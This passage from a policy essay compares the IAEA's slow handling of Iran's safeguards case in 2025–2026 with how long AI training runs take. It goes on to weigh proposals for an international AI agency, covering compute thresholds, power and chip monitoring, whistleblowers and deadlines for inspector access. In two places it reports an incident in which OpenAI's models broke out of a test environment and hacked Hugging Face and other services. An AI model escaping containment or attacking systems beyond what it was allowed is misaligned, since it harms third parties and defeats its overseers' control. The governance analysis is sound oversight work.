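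The deferral in March 2026 was due to war. On January 29 the Agency had warned Iran in writing that, without information and access, it would be unable to conclude that no declared material had been diverted. Iran answered on February 2 that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally unworkable and practically impossible. The Agency also saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. In February, Grossi was advising on verification at indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, and the Board met two days later. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5d* (2026), delivered at that meeting, warned of a drawn-out war.

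By June the United States and Iran were negotiating again. Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026), a Reuters dispatch, noted that even the milder resolution of June 10 could complicate the talks. A week later Trump and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum under which a final agreement would settle what happened to the enriched uranium, partly by diluting it in Iran under the Agency's supervision. Trump declared the memorandum finished on July 8, and the Board voted to report Iran 63 days later, at its next regular meeting. In 2005 it had made its finding 54 days after the Paris Agreement collapsed. Both times the Board acted soon after a negotiation failed, not in response to new information about Iran's breaches.

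The 454-day delay probably achieved nothing. The sponsors said that the Board's patience had not improved cooperation, and the facts support them. But an earlier report would probably have achieved little either, because Russia and China could veto new measures and the old ones were back in force by September 2025. If the Board had reported Iran when it made the finding, as it did with Syria, the report would have reached the Security Council as the bombing started.

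### What the Board decided in June 2026

The IAEA's June 2026 resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (GOV/2026/40), demanded information and access. The Arms Control Association mistook it for a new finding of noncompliance.

In the second operative paragraph the Board "recalls" that Iran's failures "constitute non-compliance". The governors were repeating their 2025 finding, though the present tense may have caused the confusion. They cited the same report of May 31, 2025, and in the preamble they attributed the finding to the resolution of June 12, 2025. They made their demand in the fifth paragraph, calling it "essential and urgent" that Iran provide complete information on its nuclear material and facilities and give the Agency the access to check it.

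The Board also stated, citing paragraph 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, that the Agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons. This gave the Board a second ground for reporting Iran to the Security Council, one that did not depend on decades-old traces, but it promised only to "stand ready to take further action".

### The vote of September 9, 2026

In the three months after that resolution, the Agency got no information about Iran's declared facilities or material and visited none of the facilities. The four sponsors added, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that the Agency still did not know the exact location of Iran's fourth declared enrichment plant, at Isfahan. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Iran told the Agency about this plant shortly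 before the June 2025 war, and that no inspector has ever seen it.

The sponsors argued that the Statute requires the Board to report a finding of noncompliance, that the Board had postponed this "mandatory action" for more than a year, and that one "procedural step" remained. They presented the resolution as narrow and technical, and said it would not close the case in Vienna or prevent a diplomatic settlement. They also said it would protect the credibility of safeguards, since the Board could hardly insist that Iran meet its obligations while treating its own as optional.

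That last point is strong, and it also counts against the sponsors. Three of them, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, had held back the earlier finding on Iran until August 2005, and all four had sponsored the resolutions of June 2025, November 2025 and June 2026, which did not report Iran to the Security Council. The Statute sets no time limit on the duty to report, so whichever governments have the votes choose the date.

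The resolution (GOV/2026/61) passed by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, wrongly states that such a resolution needs two thirds of the 35 governors. Two thirds would be 24, and the 2025 finding passed with 19. According to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), Grossi was to send the UN in New York the new resolution, the two earlier ones and his latest report, and the Board again backed a diplomatic settlement.

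Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the decision "lacks a legal basis" and would politicize a technical matter. Esmaeil Baghaei, the spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry, said that Iran had not been in noncompliance and that what the Board called violations resulted from the American and Israeli attacks. He added that about a third of the governors had not supported the resolution.

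The first part of this is wrong, because the Board made its finding the day before the attacks began, about conduct going back to 2019. The Agency's rules also require a simple majority, not consensus. The three governments also argue that the Security Council's mandate over Iran's program ended on October 18, 2025, when the resolution endorsing the 2015 deal expired. Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution* reports that they had made this argument against the June resolution too. Even if they are right about the sanctions, the expiry does not affect Iran's safeguards agreement, which rests on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or the Board's duty under the Statute. When Iran set out its objections in a note of October 1, Grossi replied that the Board's resolutions concerned safeguards problems the Agency had identified since 2020, and did not reopen the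 questions about past work covered in its 2015 report.

Baghaei's argument is stronger on the lost access. The Board demanded that Iran open its bombed sites without mentioning who had bombed them, while one of the sponsors was still threatening further attacks. The sponsors answered that, according to the Agency, no technical or nuclear safety reason kept inspectors out. In New York, the American envoy Jennifer Locetta pointed out that inspectors had worked throughout the war in Ukraine (Arab News, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, 2026). But Ukraine wants the inspectors there, while Iran may fear that if it tells the Agency where its uranium is, a future attacker will find out too. That fear could justify special arrangements for inspections, such as those agreed in Cairo, but it does not explain why Iran had left the Agency's questions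 unanswered for six years before it was attacked.

### What the Security Council did with the report

The Council was already deadlocked over Iran when the report arrived. Russia and China deny that the old sanctions returned in 2025, and they have since kept the committee that should oversee those sanctions from meeting. On September 17, eight days after the Board's vote, they vetoed an American draft to extend the mandate of the experts who were supposed to assist the committee, according to *Russia, China veto US backed anti-Iran resolution at UN Security Council* (2026), from the Iranian state television channel Press TV.

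The Council discussed the Board's report on October 27, 48 days after the vote. Russia and China tried to stop the meeting, but they could not veto a procedural decision, and 11 of the 15 members voted to hold it, according to the Iranian newspaper Kayhan's *نشست شورای امنیت سازمان ملل در پی ارجاع پرونده ایران از آژانس* (2026). Grossi told the Council that revisiting the Cairo agreement could help solve the practical problems of inspecting bombed sites, and that the Agency was ready to consider Iran's legitimate security concerns. The chronology in his November report lists the briefing but no new Council decision.

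Iran had threatened to retaliate if the Board reported it. In 2006 it carried out such a threat by ending the wider access it had given inspectors, but in 2026 it had much less access left to withdraw. It let inspectors do routine work at the Bushehr nuclear power plant in September and October but still kept them out of its other facilities. Pezeshkian said in late September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

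When the Board took up the case again on November 18, 2026, Grossi proposed "gradual, technical steps" to bring the inspectors back. Iran, Russia and China replied in a joint statement that verification could fully resume only after the attacks and threats had stopped and Iran had credible assurances that they would not recur. The Agency had last been able to estimate Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent just before the war of June 2025. Its estimate was 440.9 kilograms, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

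## How long an AI training run takes beside these delays

The uranium that inspectors lost sight of in Iran in June 2025 is a physical stock that they may one day find, weigh and seal. An AI model is a computer file, which a developer can produce in a few months and copy in much less time. Many people who want international control of AI nevertheless use the IAEA as their template.

### The proposal for an IAEA for AI

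Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, dates the idea of an IAEA for AI to mid-2023. Early supporters included academics, companies, states, the Pope and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. Belfield acknowledges that nobody had a substantive plan at the time. He proposes an International AI Agency that would copy the IAEA's main tasks by setting standards, monitoring and inspecting developers, and helping member states share the benefits of the technology.

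The agency would mostly check training runs, which developers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. When Belfield wrote, regulators in several places had settled on about 10²⁶ FLOP as the size at which a run deserved extra scrutiny. They used computation as a stand-in for danger because people often learn what a model can do only after it is trained.

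In Belfield's scheme, a developer would notify the authorities before starting a run above the threshold, and the authorities would halt any run that broke the rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for a power to stop all training above a limit, whoever is doing it. Under either scheme, a forbidden run is a run above the limit without permission.

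Critics have objected that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, that software is harder to control than uranium, and that the IAEA has itself failed. Belfield replies to the last point that the IAEA has been successful according to most assessments, including in monitoring for noncompliance. The cases from Iraq to Iran only partly support him, because inspectors usually established the facts but often did so late.

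Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that inspectors can identify a breach decades before it has consequences, but he doubts that they could do the same for AI. Inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium, whereas tests of an AI model can show that it has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. That is a serious problem for an agency that has to judge what models can do, but it matters less for Belfield's, which would start from the amount of computation.

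No AI agency like the IAEA exists as of late 2026. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) lists the UN's steps so far. Secretary-General Guterres convened an advisory body in 2023, all 193 member states adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024, and in August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is meant to assess evidence and the Dialogue to build agreement, and neither conducts inspections.

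Governments discussed going further at the General Assembly in September 2026, but accounts differ. According to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries proposed an international agency to oversee the most advanced AI. According to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, a declaration led by the same two countries, with more than 30 backers, only urged governments to explore whether they needed a new institution. Regroup Playbook's account is probably more reliable because it quotes from the declaration.

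In November Guterres asked states to agree by next year on a framework with independent oversight, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told the Russian news site Lenta.ru in October that a counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control. Belfield thought the institutions he describes might take years or decades to build.

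### How long developers train a model

Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, they train it on a huge amount of data to produce a general-purpose base model. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In post-training, they refine the base model. Much of that work is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good results and penalizes bad ones.

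The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models.

| Model | Developer | Published | Computation (FLOP) | Training time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
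| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |

Between GPT-3 and Grok 3, training computation grew more than a thousandfold but training time only sixfold, because developers mostly added more and faster chips. The four models from 2023 to 2025 each took about three months. A commenter from Epoch on the post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* also said that recent large runs often take up to 90 days. But Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, took 180 days, and ByteDance trained one large model in 21 days.

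Training runs may get longer. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of the largest language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects the growth to stop at around 8.6 months, because beyond that a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. Epoch's central estimate is that developers will reach this limit in May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. The table shows no such growth after 2023, since Grok 3 took five days less than GPT-4 with about 17 times the computation.

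Epoch's list ends in July 2025, and figures for 2026 are scarce. The American company Arcee AI reports in *Trinity Large* that it pre-trained a model in just over 30 days on 2,048 Nvidia chips, a small cluster by the standards of the leading developers. The run lasted as long as the company could afford. The model has 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). NVIDIA (2026) dates its Nemotron 3 Ultra model from December 2025 to April 2026, but that period covers the model's whole development, not a single run.

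According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers made much of their progress up to 2023 by scaling up pre-training, and have since turned to giving pre-trained models large amounts of reinforcement learning. They rarely publish how long the reinforcement learning takes, which makes the length of a full training run harder to estimate.

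*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a small project that adapted an existing 30-billion-parameter model to Cantonese. The more compute-intensive part of the reinforcement learning took 76.4 hours, or just over three days, on what works out to 16 chips. That part used about five times as much chip time as the project's pre-training and other refinements combined. The leading companies work on a vastly larger scale, so nobody can infer the length of their runs from this one. But they follow a similar order of work, and a developer that has a strong base model can improve it repeatedly without starting over.

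OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, explains that the company held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of its Astra model and restarted one on August 28, 2026, while it was still preparing to release Astra. OpenAI did not disclose how long the run would take. The three months in Epoch's table are a fair estimate for a developer starting from nothing, but one that already has a good model may need less.

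### Nine runs in 841 days

The Board took 841 days from its first written report on Iran to its 2005 finding of noncompliance. If a training run takes 90 days and a developer starts each run as soon as the last one ends, it could finish nine runs in that time. That number depends heavily on the assumed length of a run.

| Assumed length of a run | Where the assumption comes from | Complete runs in 841 days |
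|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Arcee AI's pre-training of Trinity Large | 28 |
| 90 days | Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 | 9 |
| 262 days (8.6 months) | Epoch AI's estimate of the longest worthwhile run | 3 |

Few developers would train back to back like this. Belfield wrote in 2024 that only a few companies could carry out the largest runs and only once or twice a year. At that pace, a company would complete two to five runs in 841 days. Even so, the first forbidden model would have existed for about two years before the finding.

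A run can also start and finish between two regular Board meetings. In 2026 the Board voted on Iran on June 10 and September 9. A developer that began a 90-day run on June 11 would have finished it on September 8.

If the IAEA had received an alert on the first day of a 90-day training run, it would have reached a finding before the run ended only by moving as fast as it did in the Romanian and Libyan cases, and both of those governments had confessed. At the speed of the Iraq case, the finding would have come little more than a week after the run ended.

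A count of training runs also doesn't reflect that later models are usually more capable. METR, a research organization that tests AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), tracks this change by measuring agents' time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a software engineering task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. According to Globaia, which republishes METR's data, the time horizon doubled every 129 days from 2023 to April 2026.

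At that rate, the horizon doubles about six and a half times in 841 days, which multiplies it by about 90. If agents could handle a one-hour task when a case opened, they could handle one of more than two working weeks when it closed. With a doubling time of exactly four months, the horizon would double nearly seven times and grow by a factor of about 120. This does not require a forecast, because an 841-day case that ended on April 7, 2026, the date of Globaia's data, would have begun in December 2023, well within the period that the trend covers.

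However, the measure covers only software tasks, and a 50 percent success rate is too low for most work. The horizon is based on how long a task would take a human, not how long an agent keeps running, and METR gives a margin of error for each value. The horizon also does not measure danger, so an agency would need a reason other than a ninetyfold longer horizon to forbid a model.

### What a late finding cannot undo

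A training run produces a set of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. If an agency found after two years that a developer had broken the limit, it could order the developer to delete the weights, but it could never be sure that no copy remained.

Nuclear material, by contrast, cannot be copied, and inspectors could still verify Syria's hidden uranium 15 years after the Board's finding. Inspectors cannot seal what engineers have learned from a nuclear program, but the engineers still need uranium or plutonium to use that knowledge.

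A model can also spread through theft. Belfield cites a scale from RAND, an American research institute, with five levels of protection against theft. In 2024 no AI company had reached level three, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Keeping out a hostile state requires a higher level. Companies have had two years to improve, but an agency could hardly assume that they all had.

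Other developers may also catch up. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If that gap applied to a forbidden model, the public could have downloaded a model with similar hacking skills more than a year and a half before an 841-day case ended. But the estimate was made without international limits in place, and an effective agreement would slow those developers too.

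A late finding would still have some value. Under Belfield's plan, governments could refuse the offender the chips for its next run, and countries without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips at all. The threat of losing access to chips might deter others. But these penalties would not undo the breach, whereas a nuclear finding can still lead to inspectors taking control of the material.

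### Warnings before the run begins

Comparing 841 days with 90 is unfair to the agency in one respect, because a developer needs a data center before it can begin training. Belfield considers a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP possible by 2030 and calculates that it would take tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about the demand of a city of a million people. Many steps in making the chips depend on only one to three companies worldwide. A developer could hardly assemble all this in secret or within a quarter, so an agency that tracked chip deliveries and construction could get its first alert long before the run.

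The IAEA had about ten months' warning of this kind before Iran started up the pilot plant at Natanz. The Board didn't find Iran in noncompliance until more than two years after the startup, so an early alert is useful only if the governing body acts on it.

The warning would also be less clear for AI. A data center that can train a forbidden model also does lawful work, and once it is running, further training runs require no new construction. Arcee trained a capable model on 2,048 chips, far less equipment than Belfield's example requires, although a limit would presumably allow runs of that size.

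Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Epoch estimates that the computation needed falls about threefold each year, with a range from twofold to sixfold. At the threefold rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP when an 841-day case opened would need about a twelfth of that when it closed. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want an expert panel to revise the limit regularly. Belfield concedes that his plan would be much less appealing if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large data centers unnecessary.

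### Fast steps in nuclear cases

Nuclear breaches have short phases too. A state that already has plutonium or highly enriched uranium may need only weeks to turn it into the core of a weapon, which is why the IAEA's goal for detection is one month. Syria cleared the ruins at Dair Alzour in seven weeks. As Rost points out, any member can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 90 days' notice, which is as long as the assumed training run.

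So the 90-day run is closer to the last weeks of a bomb program than to the years Iran spent building enrichment plants. Both technologies require long preparation and then a short final step, so a fair comparison would set the 841 days against the whole program in each case. By that measure AI looks less exceptional. But the IAEA can concentrate on a few materials with limited civilian uses, while preparing for a forbidden AI run looks much like a technology company's ordinary business.

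### Harm before release

Another objection is that a model does little harm until its developer releases it, so the agency has until the release date to act. This often leaves some time, since Epoch AI notes that firms do the computing for a model's research and development several months before its public release. Belfield would have regulators use this period to test finished models, and they could refuse permission to deploy them.

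That works for harm that depends on large numbers of users, such as criminals asking a public chatbot for help, but an incident in July 2026 showed that it does not work for every kind. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then paused part of its training.

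OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, its models were more dangerous inside the company than they would have been in public use. The company now treats unauthorized actions as a risk during development as well as after release. This is one incident, and the judgment about the safeguards is OpenAI's own. Still, it is hard to argue after July 2026 that an agency can safely wait until a model is released. A government that trained a model for its own intelligence service might never release it.

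### Which dates to count

An AI agency should therefore start counting time at the first specific sign that a developer is preparing a run above the limit, such as an undeclared delivery of chips. Counting from the start of the run would already be late, and counting from the model's release would be far too late.

To prevent a breach, the agency must stop a run before it crosses the limit, which can happen well before the run ends. Epoch estimates that Grok 3 used 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. At a steady pace, it would have passed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP after about 26 days. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so if the agency stopped such a run on day 60, the developer would already have a model above the limit. Stopping the run before it ended could still keep the developer from getting the full model.

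The run has to stop before the deadline, but a finding or a report to the Security Council may be able to wait. Suppose that the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, that a developer secretly starts a run like Grok 3's, and that the agency gets its first alert on the tenth day. The agency would then have 16 days to establish the facts and decide what to do. The IAEA's shortest investigation took about 50 days, in Romania, where the government had asked the inspectors to come.

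## How an AI agency could establish the facts sooner

To stop a secret training run like Grok 3's within 16 days of the first alert, an AI agency would need to hold most of the evidence before it suspected anyone, and have a right to receive the rest by a fixed date. Better inspectors alone would not be enough. In Syria, inspectors arrived after the state had cleared the main site, and other governments had withheld what they knew.

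### Notice of large runs

A declaration by the developer is the easiest evidence to get. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, already requires one. Under Article 52, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the Act's test for the most capable models, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the test if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the preamble, developers can know before training ends whether they will cross that line, because they reserve computing capacity in advance.

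How much warning this gives depends on which event starts the two weeks. At Grok 3's pace, a run passes 10²⁵ FLOP after about two and a half days. If the two weeks start then, the notice could arrive as late as day 17, nine days before the run reaches 10²⁶. If they start when the company books the chips, the notice could arrive before training begins. An AI agency should require notice a fixed number of days before training starts, because it is hard to prove when a company knew something.

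The European rule also only requires information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would go further by banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose such low limits because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model.

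A duty to give early notice of large runs shortens an investigation even though a developer with something to hide will ignore it. The agency only has to show that a large run took place and nobody declared it, not that the run exceeded the limit or had a forbidden purpose. Iran could defend its secret work at Natanz in 2003 because its arrangement with the IAEA required no such notice.

### Six layers of verification

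The agency would then have to check the declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, divides this work into four questions. Did the declared computation take place as described? Did it comply with the rules? Did anyone use a known data center for undeclared work? Does anyone have a hidden data center, or a large number of chips scattered over many sites? A cheat would look for the question the agency answers worst, so the system is only about as good as that answer. The agency would have little time, and it can save days by working on all four questions at once.

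Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification. Each could in principle answer all four questions without the others.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips run only approved system software and keep a record of their work | Some chips have early versions, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that chips exchange, and analysts compare it with the declared work | Research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
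| Sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and analysts check whether declared work accounts for them | Research; the agency would need secure computers of its own |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations confidentially | Nearly ready, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready, with the same doubt |
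| National intelligence | States collect evidence with or without cooperation | In use, but other states find it hard to check |

The layers that rely on people also protect the technical ones. A state would need engineers to tamper with chips or meters, and any of them might reveal the tampering.

### Monitoring declared data centers

Chips, taps and sensors would give the agency the fastest evidence, because they record a training run while it is under way. Power use is the simplest signal. Large training runs draw a lot of power steadily for weeks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) explains that analysts could convert a data center's energy use into a rough estimate of its computation.

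Coarse power monitoring is possible now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Nobody has published a study of how often it would raise a false alarm. Without a false-alarm rate, the agency could not plan how many inspectors it needs, and governors who disliked an accusation could dismiss it, much as some IAEA governors dismissed the words "very likely" in Syria's case.

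A power meter can show that the chips were busy but not what they were computing. The agency needs records to learn that. A developer could save its code, its data and copies of the partly trained model, and the agency could rerun randomly chosen segments of the training to see whether it gets about the same result. Researchers are also working on records that depend less on trust in the developer's hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to capture a cluster's data traffic as raw evidence of how its owner used it. The method does not determine whether the work was allowed, and it cannot find undeclared clusters.

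Timing matters as much as the quality of the records. Al Ramiah and colleagues include reviews of computing logs in their plan and compare them to tax audits. Tax audits work after the fact because a government can still collect the money years later. If an AI agency reviewed the logs only after a training run, the model would already be finished. The agency would therefore have to receive records continuously, or at least often enough to act before the run reaches the limit.

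The agency would also have to settle how long developers keep data. To protect privacy, Baker and colleagues suggest storing sensitive data only briefly, perhaps for days, if no discrepancies turn up. But an alert may come after the data is deleted. They estimate that storing the data people submit to a model adds about 0.01 percent to the cost of processing it, so cost is not the obstacle to keeping it longer. Keeping only a small random sample, which they also suggest, might make longer storage acceptable.

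Companies and armies will still worry about revealing secrets. One answer is a jointly secured computer that takes in the developer's model and data, runs tests both sides have approved, and releases only a short result such as "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has tried a related technique for confidential safety tests with Anthropic, an AI developer, and OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on privacy technology. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that such tools could make international rules credible without exposing the secrets of states and companies.

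These tools are years away from being good enough for a treaty between rivals. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. They assumed difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and governments that use AI for secret work, so their estimate may be too cautious. But the five years start only when the effort does, and there was little sign of that when they wrote. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in research grants in 2024 for one of the leading approaches, and found that most of the problems they listed were getting little or no work.

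Installing the equipment would take time too. Precise measurements might need a sensor for every chip, which means millions of devices. One sensor for each rack of servers would be much cheaper but less exact.

Until the technology is ready, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. This requires no new inventions and resembles what the IAEA does at some nuclear plants. But governments would have to concede much more than they would with a meter, because foreign inspectors would be working inside the data centers their companies and agencies depend on.

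### Finding undeclared sites

Monitoring a declared data center does not help if the training run is somewhere else. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that each state register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have 120 days to complete the register and would have to update it at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

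The notice of transfers would help the agency act sooner than the register would. The register would be updated every 90 days, which is as long as a typical training run, so a new site might not appear until its first run was over. Under the 14-day rule, any delivery of chips that the agency had not approved would itself be a breach, and inspectors could investigate it before training began. Customs and financial records, which Wasil and colleagues also recommend, could reveal some of the unapproved deliveries.

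Scher and colleagues believe that a data center with more than 100,000 H100s, or the equivalent, is hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find one with around 10,000. Smaller sites are harder to find but also compute more slowly. At the chip speed the draft assumes, 10,000 H100s would need about 117 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. If intelligence services can find sites of that size within weeks, the agency would have a good chance of stopping such a run. But the same chips would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. A strict limit protects better against models that turn out to be more dangerous than expected, but it gives inspectors far less time.

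Another weakness of intelligence is that states share it when it suits them, as the Syrian case showed. An agreement could oblige its members to hand over specific evidence within days, though it is hard to see what would have made Israel do so in 2007. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other. That may work for detection, but governors who distrusted American evidence on Syria would probably distrust it again. The agency would need its own evidence to confirm a tip. Harack and colleagues think that observation from outside can show the broad outline of a state's investment in chips and power but little about what it computes.

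People who work on a training run know what it is for, and developers of large models need many such people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors companies listed for three models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. To show that rewards for whistleblowers can work, Wasil and colleagues cite the American securities regulator, which pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information leads to. In one case, three whistleblowers shared $83 million after exposing how the bank Merrill Lynch had misused its customers' money.

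An engineer who reports a secret government project risks much more than a bank whistleblower, and may have no safe way to reach the agency. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors regularly meet staff in person, which makes it harder for an employer to keep staff from reaching the agency. They also warn that AI may take over much of the engineering, leaving fewer people who could report a violation, so this layer may be less useful later, though it is among the easiest to set up now.

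### What uranium leaves behind

IAEA inspectors have often been able to find evidence despite delays because uranium is hard to remove completely. They wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories check the cloths for microscopic uranium particles and measure how enriched they are. In 2003 Iran renovated the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, before it let inspectors take samples there, but they still found particles of enriched uranium. The particles that inspectors found in Syria in 2024 had lasted even longer.

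Computation leaves nothing comparable. A run draws power and gives off heat, but both stop when it ends, and the chips can then be used for other work. The run leaves behind mostly information, such as logs, saved copies of the model and the model itself, and the party under suspicion holds all of it. A power company may also have kept meter readings, a supplier may have kept delivery records, and the engineers will remember what they did. This evidence could support a case, but it would seldom show how much computation a particular run used.

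Inspectors who reach a uranium site late may still be able to tell whether a violation took place, but at a data center they may find the same racks of chips either way. An AI agency's inspectors therefore need both records that start before the dispute and a date by which they must be let in.

### The 24-day limit in the Iran deal

The IAEA's standard agreement sets no deadline for resolving a dispute over access. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set one for sites that Iran had not declared. Under Annex I of the deal, the Agency first had to explain its concerns and ask Iran for clarification. If Iran's answer did not satisfy the Agency, it could request access, and Iran could propose another way to resolve the question. The two sides had 14 days to agree. If they failed, the dispute went to a commission of the deal's eight members (Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom,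 the United States and the European Union), which had seven days to decide what Iran must do. Iran then had three days to do it, for a total of 24 days.

The commission needed only five votes, so its Western members could outvote Iran, Russia and China together. The Agency also did not have to prove a breach first.

Critics thought 24 days was far too long. Olli Heinonen, the former inspector, argued that Iran could remove the signs of small-scale work in that time. The American energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, who had helped negotiate the deal, answered that uranium would leave traces anyway. The Kalaye case supports Moniz on work with uranium. Heinonen's objection is stronger for work without it, such as testing explosives or making centrifuge parts, and an AI training run is more like that kind of work. The 24 days also began only with the formal request for access, so Iran could have used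 the earlier exchange of questions to gain time.

The Agency is not known to have used the procedure. In its 2020 dispute with Iran over access to two places, it relied on the Additional Protocol instead, and the dispute lasted for months. By comparison, 24 days looks short, and defenders of the deal were right that a deadline was better than none.

Twenty-four days would still be too long for AI. If the agency asked for access on day 10 of a run like Grok 3's, the 24 days would end on day 34, about a week after the run had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. If the governing body needed a week to act before the run passed that point, the agency would have nine days to settle any dispute about access and examine what it found. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any registered cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. That rule would limit where states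 may put their chips, but it would do little good if a government could delay the inspectors' entry once they arrived.

### When a state refuses

A deadline works only if missing it has consequences for the state. Baker and colleagues point out that the agency could presume that a state that refuses is hiding a violation, or that the agreement could make the refusal itself a violation.

The first is a weak basis for a finding, because states have other reasons to keep foreigners out. A data center may process military intelligence, or a company may fear for its trade secrets. A presumption would also invite the accused state to argue about its motives, and such arguments took up a lot of time in the Iran and Syria cases.

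Making a refusal of access a breach avoids this. The agency's staff would only have to report that they asked for access on a certain date, that they were entitled to it, and that the deadline passed without it. Governors could check this in an afternoon. Paragraph 19 of the IAEA's standard agreement comes close, but it doesn't say how long inspectors must seek access before the Board can act. That left the Board free to act quickly on North Korea's refusal and to tolerate Syria's for years.

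A serious argument against the rule is that a hostile government could feed the agency false tips about a rival's most secret facilities, forcing the rival to choose between opening them and being found in breach. The agency would therefore need to show specific grounds for a request and first offer a less intrusive check, such as sealed power readings or a test that returns only a yes or no. The Iran deal similarly let Iran propose alternatives. A state that rejected such offers, as Syria did, would have a much weaker claim that it was only protecting its secrets.

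The rule would stop a state from gaining time by leaving open whether a forbidden run had taken place, though it would not establish whether one had.

### Two incidents in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gives some idea of how fast investigators can work on AI when the company cooperates. The attack ran from July 11 to 13, 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. By July 20, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI had concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published their outside reports on August 26, 44 days after the attack ended.

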